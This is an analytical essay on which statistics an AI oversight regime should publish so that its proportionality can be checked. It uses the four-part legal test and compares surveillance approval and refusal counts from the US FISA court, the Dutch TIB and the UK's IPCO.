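# What an AI Oversight Regime Should Publish So That Its Proportionality Can Be Checked

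## What proportionality means and which AI powers it applies to

Governments have begun to take legal powers over artificial intelligence. Some can make a company report accidents involving its systems, some can order AI-generated material off the internet, and some want to decide whether a company may release a new model. An oversight regime is a body with legal power over other people's conduct, together with the rules and procedures for using that power. Proportionality is the requirement that each measure the regime takes serve a legitimate aim, be able to advance that aim, go no further than needed, and not impose burdens that outweigh its benefits. Courts in many countries apply this requirement one case at a time, using the case file.

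Few outsiders can see the file on an individual case. A journalist, a researcher or a member of parliament usually sees only the regime's totals, such as the number of requests and orders that year, and has to judge from them whether the regime uses its power too heavily, too lightly or about right. Suppose a regulator reports that it received 1,000 requests to take down AI-generated videos last year and granted 400. Readers can't tell from those figures whether 400 is a lot, though publishing different figures might help.

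### The four-part test

British courts take their version of the test from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about financial sanctions. One of the judges, Lord Reed, set out four questions, which in plainer words are these:

1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting someone's rights?
2. Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
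3. Necessity: could a less intrusive measure have done the job without an unacceptable loss of effect?
4. Balance: do the effects on the people who bear the measure outweigh the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will advance it?

The last clause is easy to miss but important, because it means a regulator can't use the full importance of a serious aim to justify an order that barely advances it.

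Lord Reed dissented on the result, but the majority accepted this statement of the law, and later judgments such as *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* repeat it. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* describes a similar test, which requires a "pressing and substantial" goal and a causal link between the measure and that goal. A government that fails any step loses, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Oakes test* (2019), although the necessity step lets it choose among reasonable alternatives. American courts have no such general doctrine, as *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* points out, so an American AI regulator would not face the test under that name. The test is still a good checklist for an outsider because it requires the government to give reasons.

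Bank Mellat shows how much evidence the test can require. In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the whole UK financial sector to stop dealing with the bank, citing its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank had issued about $11 billion in letters of credit in the year to March 2009, roughly a quarter of it for business through the UK. It estimated its lost revenue at about $25 million a year. Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment for the UK Supreme Court, called for "an exacting analysis of the factual case advanced in defence of the measure". The court struck the order down by five votes to four because comparable banks posed the same risk and the Treasury had not justified singling out this one.

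The case therefore depended on a comparison with banks that the Treasury had not restricted. Even a complete list of the orders made would not have contained that comparison. Four judges who had read the same papers thought the order proportionate because they gave the Treasury more latitude. Since nine judges with the full file disagreed, an annual table can't be expected to settle whether an order is proportionate.

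### One order to remove a video

In an invented case, a regulator orders a platform to remove an AI-generated video in which the head of a bank appears to announce that withdrawals will stop on Friday. The regulator wants to prevent a bank run. The person who uploaded the video calls it satire.

The evidence for a legitimate aim is the law that grants the power and the reason the regulator recorded when it acted. A breakdown of orders by stated reason would help a little, because an outsider could see whether a regulator was using an anti-fraud power against political jokes. But counts can't settle whether preventing a bank run justifies limiting speech, which is a question of law and values. It also matters when the reason was recorded. In Bank Mellat, the majority objected that ministers had given Parliament a different justification from the one the Treasury later defended in court. A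 regime that classifies its orders by reason only when it writes its annual report invites the same objection.

Statistics are most useful for checking *suitability*. The regulator could publish the time from order to removal, the share of all views that came before removal, and the number of copies people uploaded in the following week. If most viewing is over before a typical order takes effect, the power does little to achieve its aim. The figures still need a comparison, because interest in most videos fades without any order.

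Evidence of necessity concerns the milder steps the regulator didn't take, such as requiring a label, asking the platform to stop recommending the video, or letting the bank publish a denial. Figures can show how often the regulator tried each of these steps first, and a controlled trial could show how well labels work on average, but neither would prove that a label would have been enough for this video. A regulator that went straight to removal in all 400 of its cases would need to explain why, though it might have a reasonable explanation, for instance that platforms had already labelled the videos before anyone complained.

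*Balance.* A regulator can count some of the burdens, such as the days a lawful video stayed offline or the subscribers who lost a channel. It can also count some of the harm, if it can estimate how many people would have acted on the fake. These numbers can show that taking down one clip for two days is a far smaller burden than closing an account for good. But satire and bank deposits have no common unit, so the numbers can't settle how much satire it is worth losing to prevent panicked withdrawals.

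### Three powers, in force and proposed

Incident-reporting rules require a company to tell an authority when its AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that include such duties for the most advanced models. California's law has applied since January 2026. There is no federal equivalent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that a bill with incident-reporting and outside-audit duties had yet to reach the House floor.

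Takedown powers, which make a platform remove content or close an account, are in force in both the European Union and the United States. The EU's Digital Services Act governs official orders against illegal content, whether or not AI made it. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

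Licensing, or release approval, makes a company wait for permission before it releases a model. In the United States, it formally exists only as a proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills pending in Congress as of December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing regime. China already has something similar, a registration process for AI products that the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes as a licensing regime with a government veto.

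On paper, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme, in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Section 3(c) disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and it lifted them on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Between those dates, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. News outlets reported on July 8 that the general launch had been cleared.

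*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) comes from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group and fierce critic of this administration, so its account of motives deserves some caution. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The sequence of events supports the critics, at least about the effect of the administration's approach. Hashim and colleagues also read the MONITOR Act as putting that approach into law. The legal form still matters because a mandatory permit would need a basis in statute, as Just Security argued when the order came out.

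It also matters for statistics, because a request that a company feels unable to refuse leaves no application or refusal to count. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the result a "shadow AI policy", meaning case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Even the reach of the formal measure is hard to determine from outside. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable, while the Center for American Progress said they removed the public's access to the models altogether. Counting only the people named in the ban would have missed many of those who lost access.

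### Who asks, who decides and who bears the result

Each of these powers involves up to four parties. A requester asks for an action, and a decision-maker grants or refuses the request. An affected person bears the consequences. An outside checker, who has no stake in the individual case, examines how the decision-maker behaves. Surveillance is a useful comparison for the AI powers because its statistics have the longest history.

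| Setting | Requester | Decision-maker | Affected person | Outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Police or intelligence agency | Judge | The target, who usually doesn't know | Legislature, inspector |
| Takedown | Person in the image, police or another complainant | Regulator, court or platform | Uploader and viewers; the complainant, if the request fails | Appeal body, researchers |
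| Licensing | Company with a new model | State agency | The company, its customers, and anyone the model might harm | Court, legislature |
| Incident reporting | Nobody | Company decides whether to report; agency decides how to respond | People the incident hurt; the company under investigation | Auditor, press |

In surveillance the state applies to a judge, while in licensing a company applies to the state. The most obvious statistic, the approval rate (the share of counted applications that were approved), therefore means different things in the two settings. A 98 percent rate in surveillance means the judge let the state intrude in nearly every case, so a sceptic will ask whether the judge is a rubber stamp for too much intervention. The same rate in licensing means the state rarely intervened, so the sceptic will worry first that dangerous models are getting through. Incident reporting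 has no approval rate because it involves no applications. It has a count of reports, and a jump from 50 to 200 could mean more accidents, more honest companies or a wider definition of "incident".

The number of appeals also means different things for surveillance and licensing. A surveillance target who never learns of the warrant can't contest it, so an absence of appeals is not reassuring. A company that is refused a licence knows at once and has lawyers, so its decision not to appeal is more informative, though it may also fear annoying an agency it will need again next year. People later harmed by a wrongly approved model took no part in the application, so they will not appear in the appeal figures.

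One body can also fill two of these roles. In the Bank Mellat case, the Treasury acted on its own initiative, so it was both requester and decision-maker. It gave the bank no notice, which the UK Supreme Court held by six votes to three was unfair, because consulting the bank first would have caused no significant practical difficulty. A regime could easily publish the share of its orders in which the affected person could respond beforehand. That figure wouldn't prove any order right, but if it were very low, outsiders would know to examine the orders made without that opportunity.

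### Whose transparency

Much of what is called transparency in AI policy concerns companies. The state incident-reporting laws are mostly of this type. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported another example in December, a plan under which leading AI developers will hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors will check the developers, not the White House.

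The regime's own transparency depends on publishing its rules and decisions, and the same White House has published very little of either. It finalised its framework for testing advanced models in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. A month later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. Without the rules, a count of models tested or delayed would mean almost nothing, because nobody could say what share of the eligible models it represented.

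Proportionality is a test of the regime's conduct, so checking it requires figures about the regime. Company disclosures, however many, can't replace those figures, but they can sometimes serve as a cross-check. For example, the public learned from OpenAI's announcement that the government had asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6.

### Too much and too little

Some critics of AI oversight fear that it gives government too much power, while others think it is too weak. The James Madison Institute worries that an administration that vets models before release could extract concessions from the companies that need its approval. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says voluntary reports from companies have proven insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, with the ability to investigate. These positions are compatible. The Center for American Progress, for example,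 accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants disclosure and court review to go with it.

The legal test is better suited to detecting heavy-handedness than neglect, because a case like Bank Mellat reaches court when someone subject to a measure challenges it. The victim of a fake video that a regulator declined to remove will often have no order to challenge. An outsider who asked only the courts' questions could therefore easily miss neglect.

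The regulator with 1,000 requests and 400 removals shows why the figures have to cover both wrongful removals and wrongful refusals. Suppose that exactly 400 of the 1,000 videos broke the rule. A careful regulator might remove 380 of those and 20 lawful videos by mistake, leaving 20 unlawful ones online. A careless one might remove 240 unlawful videos and 160 lawful ones, leaving 160 unlawful ones online. Both would publish the same totals and the same 40 percent approval rate. The careless regulator is too strict with lawful videos and too lenient with unlawful ones, so telling it to order fewer removals, or more, would reduce one kind of mistake at the risk of increasing the other. To tell the two regulators apart, an outsider needs separate estimates of the mistakes among the 400 removals and among the 600 refusals.

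## Counting applications and what became of them

The invented regulator with 1,000 takedown requests and 400 removals had to decide what to count as a request. Suppose a police officer emails a draft request, a staff member replies that it names the wrong account, and the officer sends a corrected version, which the regulator grants. The regulator could count this as one request, which it granted, or as two, one refused and one granted. If the officer had given up after the reply, the regulator might not have counted a request at all.

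An application is a request for permission to act, and it often goes through several versions. The applicant first shows the decision-maker a draft, called the proposed application, and may revise or drop it after receiving comments. The version the applicant then formally files is the final application. The decision-maker rules on that version, and after a refusal the applicant may fix the problem and try again. A regime that starts counting at the final application leaves out the weak drafts that applicants dropped or repaired, which makes its approval rate look higher.

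Outsiders usually can't tell how much higher. But in the United States, two official bodies count the same surveillance applications from different starting points, and both publish their results.

### One American court, two official counts

The 11 federal judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decide in secret whether US agencies may spy on suspected foreign agents and terrorists. Under the court's rules, the government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a judge to consider it. The court examines the draft and may ask questions or warn that it won't grant the request as it stands. The government can then add facts, accept a narrower order or drop the request. If it goes ahead, it signs and files the final application, and a judge rules on it.

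The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications. In its letter to Congress about 2025, it reported filing 254, of which 250 sought electronic surveillance and four sought only physical searches. The court approved all 250 and modified the orders in eight. The letter also gives figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which counts applications from the time they are proposed. It counted 257 applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both.

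| Outcome in 2025 | Final applications for electronic surveillance | Proposed applications for surveillance or search |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Granted without changes to the order | 242 (96.8%) | 157 (61.1%) |
| Granted with a modified order | 8 (3.2%) | 82 (31.9%) |
| Denied in part | None listed | 15 (5.8%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1.2%) |

The court approved 100 percent of the surveillance applications filed in 2025, but it left only 61 percent of the government's proposals unchanged. Both figures are correct because each is calculated from a different base. Dividing the three denials by 250, or the eight modifications by 257, would use the wrong base and produce a meaningless percentage.

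The two totals fit together quite well. If you add the applications that the court granted, modified or denied in part on the second count, you get 254, which is also the number of final applications that the government filed. The natural reading is that the three applications denied in full never got past the draft stage, so they left no trace in the Justice Department's count. (The match could be partly luck, because the court also acted in 2025 on one application left over from 2024.)

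The starting point makes little difference to the approval rate. The government got at least part of what it wanted in 254 of 257 cases, or 98.8 percent. The share of orders that went through unchanged differs much more, dropping by almost 36 percentage points. The count of final applications therefore hides mostly editing and very few outright refusals.

The same problem appears in the figures for business records, for which the government filed only three applications in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the court modified none of the orders, while the courts' figures count all three as modified. Both can be right, because the court could have made its changes to the drafts, leaving nothing to change in the final versions.

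### What counts as a change

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts set out its definitions in its report for 2024. An order counts as modified if the court changed it in substance, for instance by shortening the surveillance, changing the description of the target or adding a duty to report back. An application counts as denied in part if the court allowed some targets or premises but not others. Full denials include cases where the government withdrew an application, or never filed the final version, after learning the court wouldn't grant it.

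The rule about withdrawals is worth copying, because without it an agency could keep its refusal rate at zero by withdrawing every application that was about to be refused.

But the rule covers only drafts that the government dropped after a warning from the court. Drafts that it dropped for its own reasons aren't in the total, so the term "proposed applications" is slightly too broad. The count also doesn't show when a judge's questions lead the government to provide better evidence for the same order, which is another common result of judicial scrutiny. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reports an example from Judge James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021. A judge might ask how the government knows that the target will use a certain computer, "as opposed to his wife". Suppose the government answers with better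 evidence and the judge signs the order as proposed. The question may have protected the wife from a mistake, but the office records the application as granted because it counts changes to the order, not changes to the supporting facts.

The count can also exaggerate how much orders were cut back. An order counts as "modified" whether it gained a reporting duty or had its surveillance period greatly shortened, so the 82 modifications in 2025 could be mostly administrative changes or mostly serious cuts. For outsiders to know the difference, a regime would have to publish how many orders had a target or method removed, or their duration shortened.

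The court can appoint an outside lawyer to advise it on a new legal question. Since 2017 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has reported any case in which the court told the government it was considering such an appointment and the government then dropped or changed the application, which removed the question. There were no such cases in 2024, but the figure is still useful because without it an agency could keep its hardest legal questions away from outside lawyers without anyone noticing.

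With fixed definitions, outsiders can at least compare one year with the next. In 2024 the court decided 307 applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. It granted 228 unchanged (74 percent), modified 64 (21 percent) and denied 15 in part (5 percent). It denied none in full. The share granted unchanged fell by about 13 percentage points in 2025, but outsiders can't tell from the totals whether the judges became stricter, the drafts got worse or the government made more difficult requests.

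### The "rubber stamp" charge

For most of the history of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the public saw only the count of final applications, which made the court look bad. Between 1979 and 2012 it denied 11 of about 33,900 requests, or roughly one in 3,100, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

In October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted over three months that year had undergone substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. This is consistent with the 11 denials, since an application can change a great deal and still be approved. Walton's figure also included changes to the information that the government supplied, which the "modified" category in today's reports leaves out.

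Congress then made the courts publish their own figures. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must give the number of applications submitted, granted, modified and denied, broken down by the section of the law the government relied on. The law doesn't require a count of partial denials, but the office has listed them separately since its report for 2016.

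The Washington Times (2018) reported that in 2017 the court denied 26 of 1,614 applications in full and 50 in part, compared with a total of 21 rejections in the roughly 40 years before President Trump took office. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the court rejected more applications in one year than in the previous four decades.

Most of that contrast probably comes from a change in how denials are counted. A draft that the government dropped after a warning now counts as a denial, but the older statistics left it out. Nobody can redo the old figures, because nobody published the number of dropped drafts. The 26 full denials in 2017 were 1.6 percent of that year's applications. If the court had blocked the same share of the earlier 33,900 requests, it would have stopped about 550 of them, not 11, so the older count could have missed more than 500. The earlier judges may also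 have been more lenient, but the published record doesn't settle whether they were. The older statistics have no figure to compare with the 50 partial denials.

The new rules can't explain the change from 2016 to 2017, though, because the law and the separate heading for partial denials were both in place by 2016. Between those years, the share of applications granted fell from 79 to 71 percent, and full denials seem to have risen too. If the court had rejected 11 applications by the end of 2012 and 21 by the time Trump took office, it rejected only about ten in the four years between, compared with 26 in 2017 alone. So something changed in 2017, either in the court or in what the government sent it, but the rise in denials was much smaller than the comparison with 40 years of history suggested.

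The Washington Times also described the 79 and 71 percent as the shares of applications that the court "approved", which can't be right in the ordinary sense of the word. Full and partial denials made up less than 5 percent of the total in 2017, so the remaining 24 percent or so must be modified orders, which the government also received. About 98 percent of applications, including those modified or partly denied, led to some kind of permission.

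That 24 percent is also very close to the figure in Walton's letter. The definitions differ, so the match is only limited evidence that the judges were already making changes on this scale when the official statistics showed almost no denials.

In March 2026, Boasberg was still answering the charge that the court is a rubber stamp. He told a privacy conference that it requires changes to about 20 percent of applications before approving them, which agrees well with the 2024 figures. A month later, the 2025 figures showed that the court had modified 32 percent of applications, or 38 percent counting partial denials. A court that alters more than a third of the applications it receives is reading them. The figures don't show whether it makes the right changes, or enough of them, and even a very strict court would approve most applications if agencies had learned to send only the ones it would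 accept.

### Refused, repaired and approved in the Netherlands

In the Dutch procedure, by contrast, much of the correction happens after a formal refusal. When the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) or its military counterpart (MIVD) wants to tap a phone or hack a computer, it first asks a minister. If the minister agrees, the request goes to the TIB, a review board with two members from the judiciary and one technical expert. The board's decision is binding, and except in urgent cases, the service can't start until the board has found the minister's permission lawful.

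The board applies five tests. Two match the necessity and balance steps of the courts' test, though the board calls only the balance step "proportionality". The other three require the service to need the power in the first place, aim it as narrowly as possible and meet the formal requirements of the law.

In 2025 the board judged 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful, or 4.5 percent. A permission usually lasts three months, and the board counts each renewal as a new request, so a two-year wiretap could be counted about eight times. The total excludes requests that the minister turned down, because those never reach the board.

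In more than half of the 206 cases, the board found at least some failure of proportionality. The next most common problem was a poorly aimed request, followed by a lack of need. Someone checking proportionality would want this kind of breakdown, but the American figures don't include one. They show that the court denied three applications in full, but not which part of the legal standard those applications failed.

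The TIB also counts a request as failing "on proportionality" when it leaves out a safeguard or doesn't mention that someone else shares the target's device, so a failure in these figures doesn't always mean the service went too far. The TIB regards such omissions as careless and avoidable. Avoidable mistakes accounted for more than 25 percent of the AIVD's refusals and about 15 percent of the MIVD's, and the TIB partly blames a decision, mainly at the AIVD, to do less internal legal checking. Worse paperwork therefore explains some of the increase in the share of requests found unlawful, from 3.6 percent in 2024 to 4.5 percent.

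Other refusals were about substance. The services often wanted to use their powers on "non-targets", meaning people or companies who aren't a threat but may have information about someone who is. The board accepts this in some circumstances, though not on the scale the services would like. Separate counts of these refusals and those caused by a missing paragraph would help, because the two call for very different remedies.

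In almost 70 percent of the 206 refusals, the service submitted a revised request, for example one that used the power in fewer situations, and the board approved it. That left 60 requests, a residual refusal rate (the share of applications still refused after correction and resubmission) of 1.3 percent. The board reckons that about once a week the services want to use a power in a way it considers unlawful even after changes.

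An outsider should use the 4.5 percent figure to see how often the board stopped a request in its original form, and the 1.3 percent figure to see how often the service ended up without the power. Most of the stopped requests eventually went ahead, so quoting only the 4.5 percent makes the board look more obstructive than it is. The 1.3 percent alone leaves out more than 140 cases in which the board made the services improve their requests.

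The Dutch procedure also makes the American numbers easier to understand. If the board began reading drafts and giving informal warnings, the services would fix most of the weak requests before filing them, and the 206 formal refusals might fall to about 60. The published refusal rate would then drop by more than two-thirds, even though the same taps and hacks would go ahead. Comparing two oversight bodies by their refusal rates therefore requires knowing whether each one comments on drafts.

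The 60 leftover cases include requests that the board refused more than once and requests that the services never sent back. A service might abandon a request because it accepted the board's reasons, the threat had passed, or it had found another way to get the information. Only the repeat refusals show that the board and the service still disagreed after a second look.

If the board refuses a request in December and approves the revised version in January, the correction could belong to either year. Cohort counting assigns each correction to the period of the original decision, so the numbers add up. The figures for a given year then change a little as late corrections come in, and the regime has to publish an updated version.

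A case from 2024 shows why a single request should be followed from start to finish. The TIB noticed a legal defect in a request and asked the AIVD about it, and the AIVD withdrew the request. Much later the AIVD resubmitted it under the urgent procedure, giving reasons that didn't match what the TIB already knew. The TIB ruled that the AIVD had no right to use the urgent procedure, and the AIVD had to destroy what it had collected. In a table of annual totals, this would look like one withdrawal and, some time later, one unrelated urgent request.

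Urgent requests should be reported separately because the board checks their lawfulness only after the minister has given oral permission and the service has started work. The services used this route for 2.9 percent of requests in 2025, and in four cases the board found that they shouldn't have. In July 2024 the board and another watchdog complained that, in more than half of urgent cases, the AIVD had taken over ten days to send the minister a written record of the oral permission. A regime could report that every urgent case was reviewed and still let unlawful surveillance run for weeks, so it should publish the wait for review as well as the number of cases.

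Publishing raw numbers along with percentages lets anyone check for errors, which even careful bodies sometimes make. In its report for 2024, the TIB gave 199 urgent requests, or 4.5 percent of the total, but a year later it gave the 2024 share as 4.8 percent. The earlier figure looks right, since 199 divided by the total of 4,445 is 4.5 percent.

### Thirteen refusals in Britain

British police and intelligence agencies also face a two-stage procedure for using their most intrusive powers. A minister or senior officer approves the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner then reviews that decision. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner's official account of the system, the Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024. They asked for clarification in 93 cases, most of which they could approve after receiving enough information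 or a revised application.

There were 7,215 applications to use the powers for which IPCO's main breakdown lists refusals by Judicial Commissioners, so the 13 refusals amount to a rate of 0.18 percent. That is low, but it is 50 times the rate of about 0.004 percent you would get by using the report's headline total of 363,656 warrants and authorisations. The headline total is the wrong base because the great majority of those authorisations were for communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where, and most of them never go to a Judicial Commissioner.

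The 13 refusals were also unevenly spread. The commissioners refused eight of 3,036 applications for warrants to hack devices, and three of 144 requests to keep confidential material between lawyers and their clients, or about 2 percent. An overall rate would hide how much more likely they were to refuse the second kind of request.

The 93 requests for clarification are harder to classify. A Dutch board might have refused some of those applications before approving them at the second attempt, and they would then have been counted as refusals. If all 93 were counted that way and none overlapped with the 13, the British rate would be about 1.5 percent, still only a third of the Dutch 4.5 percent. This is a rough upper limit for the resistance visible in the figures, and it can't show that the Dutch board is stricter. The applications might be different, and none of these numbers would include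 private discussions before an application reaches a commissioner.

IPCO's own staff decide most requests for communications data, and the figures for these requests are the most complete. In 2024 the office received 329,098 applications. It authorised 291,345 (88.5 percent), returned 29,129 for rework (8.9 percent) and rejected 65 (0.02 percent). Applicants withdrew another 8,558 (2.6 percent), and one was still waiting for a decision at the end of the year. These five figures add up to the total.

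IPCO rejects one application in 5,000, but it sends applications back almost 450 times as often, so the rejection rate is a very weak measure of how closely its staff look. IPCO treats the returns as evidence of its scrutiny, which is fair up to a point. It also describes the rise in returns from 2023 to 2024 as slight, although they rose 28 percent, from 22,688 to 29,129.

The office also publishes its reasons for returning applications. It cited necessity 8,320 times and proportionality 5,710 times, while many other returns involved errors such as wrong dates or inaccurate details. One application can have several problems, so the 29,129 returns produced 46,185 reasons. Necessity accounts for 18 percent of the reasons but, if it was cited no more than once per application, it affected about 29 percent of the returned applications. A regime that reports grounds for refusal should give both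 percentages, because one is easily mistaken for the other.

These totals don't show how many of the returned applications were resubmitted, or how many of those the staff then authorised. If a resubmitted application is counted again, some requests are in the 329,098 twice, and the share of requests that eventually succeeded is higher than 88.5 percent.

The commissioner's office published a newer British report, with figures for 2025, on October 29, 2026 (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog*). *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives three counts of communications data from that report. Authorities submitted 349,097 applications to the office, the office authorised 316,961, and there were 346,998 authorisations of all types. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, spoke of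 more than 350,000. The count of all authorisations is higher than the count of those the office made because some authorities can approve certain requests without going through it. Neither article gives the number of refusals by Judicial Commissioners in 2025, so 2024 remains the year to compare.

### The outcomes side by side

The rows below are the least that an oversight regime should publish about its applications. None of the three systems fills them all.

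| Outcome | US court, 2025, proposed applications | Dutch board, 2025 | UK Judicial Commissioners, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications counted | 257 | 4,615 | 7,215 |
| Granted as filed | 157 (61.1%) | 4,409 found lawful (95.5%), revised requests not separated | 7,202 approved (99.8%), revised requests not separated |
| Narrowed or otherwise changed | 97 (37.7%), including 15 denied in part | Not separated from other corrections | Some of the 93 clarification cases |
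| Withdrawn | Counted as denied if the court had warned the government | Not separated | Not separated |
| Refused, by ground | 3 (1.2%), no grounds given | 206 (4.5%), more than half partly for lack of proportionality | 13 (0.2%), by type of power only |
| Resubmitted | Not separated | Almost 70% of the 206 came back and won approval | Not separated |
| Finally refused | Not separated | 60 (1.3%), including requests never sent back | Not separated |
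| Urgent | Not separated | 2.9% | 264 interception and 565 hacking warrants |

A regime that added these categories together would count some applications twice, because only "granted as filed", "narrowed", "withdrawn" and "finally refused" describe how an application ended. A first refusal and a resubmission happen before the end, and "urgent" describes the procedure used. The simplest solution is to give each request a number when the decision-maker first sees it, and to keep that number through every revision. The regime can then count each request once, by how it ended, and report first refusals, resubmissions and urgent requests separately.

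The regulator with 1,000 takedown requests might report that it granted 250 as filed and another 100 after narrowing them, for example from closing an account to removing a single video. Applicants withdrew 120. The regulator refused the remaining 530 at first, then granted 50 of those after the applicants corrected them, leaving 480 finally refused. The total is still 400 grants, but a reader can now see that the first refusal rate was 53 percent, that the residual refusal rate was 48 percent, and that 150 of the 400 removals went ahead only after someone had changed the request. If the regulator also gave the ground for each of the 530 refusals, the reader would know how many requests failed because they asked for too much and how many because they named the wrong account.

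## What a high approval rate does and does not show

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court gave the government at least part of what it wanted in 98.8 percent of cases in 2025, even counting from the first draft of each application. This fuller count doesn't settle whether the court is doing its job. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2014) argues that nobody can tell from the approval rate. The argument is about which requests a court gets to see, and it applies to any regime where the same few applicants return repeatedly, probably including one that licenses AI models.

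### Why an agency rarely files a request it will lose

Clarke starts from the premise that applications are burdensome. The US Justice Department has complained that they tie up scarce intelligence experts, and a lawyer who keeps making losing arguments to the same judges will soon be embarrassed. Alston & Bird's *The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, a detailed defence of the court, adds that each application needs signatures from senior officials, and that getting them takes so much work that agencies apply only in high-value investigations.

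The next premise is that the applicant knows the standard from long experience. The government had been filing requests for more than three decades, so it had a good idea of how the court would treat another one.

Finally, the court signals its view in advance by commenting on drafts. Clarke thinks this turns a high approval rate into a nearly perfect one. Without those comments, an agency might well file a request that had an 80 percent chance of success, and its occasional losses would lower the rate. Once it has seen them, it can revise the request until approval is almost certain, or drop it.

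If all three premises hold, the agency will rarely file a losing case.

The idea comes from research on civil lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach court are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain their model. Imagine arranging accidents along a line according to how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard as a point on the line. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of that point and loses every case on the other. Each party estimates where its own case falls, with some error, and they go to trial only if

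P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. They go to trial if the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the sum in dispute, exceeds what they would save by settling.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and settling would save $20,000. The parties then go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. Suppose also that the defendant reads the facts as more favourable to the defence than the plaintiff does, by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical error). If the plaintiff thinks the case falls exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant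 estimates 16 percent, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case falls two standard deviations short, the estimates are 2.2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they settle. Cases the plaintiff is almost certain to win settle for the same reason, so judges see mostly close cases.

Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would therefore win about half of all trials if both sides had equal stakes and could forecast accurately. Most later studies found other percentages, but the basic point about selection has held up well. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed medical malpractice claim files. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the others.

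Clarke applies the same reasoning to one-sided hearings and gets a very different success rate. A surveillance agency has nobody to settle with and gets nothing unless it applies. It therefore files the cases it would clearly win, which civil litigants would have settled, and leaves out those it would probably lose.

If that is right, other one-sided proceedings should also have very high approval rates. Clarke collected several:

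| Proceeding | Period | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence surveillance | 1979–2012 | 33,900 | 99.97% |
| State and federal wiretaps in criminal cases | 1968–2012 | 50,419 | 99.93% |
| Search warrants with delayed notice to the target | Year to September 2008 | 763 | 99.6% |
| Requests to re-examine a patent | 1981–2013 | 12,874 | 92% |
| Restraining orders for domestic abuse, Connecticut | 2009–2013 | Not given | 90% |

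The pattern fits the argument quite well, even in the last row. Most people who ask for a restraining order have probably never asked for one before, so they know the standard less well than a police force does, and you would expect more of their requests to be refused.

### Two courts with the same approval rate

Suppose that in each of two countries, an agency could make 1,000 surveillance requests in a year, 700 of which would meet the legal standard. One country has a careful agency and a strict judge. The agency files the 700 justified requests and three that it wrongly thinks are justified, and the judge refuses those three. The other country has a careless agency and a lax judge. The agency files all 1,000 requests, and the judge refuses four of the unjustified ones.

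| | Strict judge, careful agency | Lax judge, careless agency |
|---|---|---|
| Justified requests | 700 | 700 |
| Requests filed | 703 | 1,000 |
| Requests approved | 700 | 996 |
| Approval rate | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Wrong grants | 0 | 296 |

A wrong grant is an approval of something the standard forbids. The lax judge makes 296 wrong grants, yet has the same approval rate as the strict judge and one more refusal. Since a strict court and a lax one would both approve 99.6 percent, that rate shouldn't change your mind about which kind a court is.

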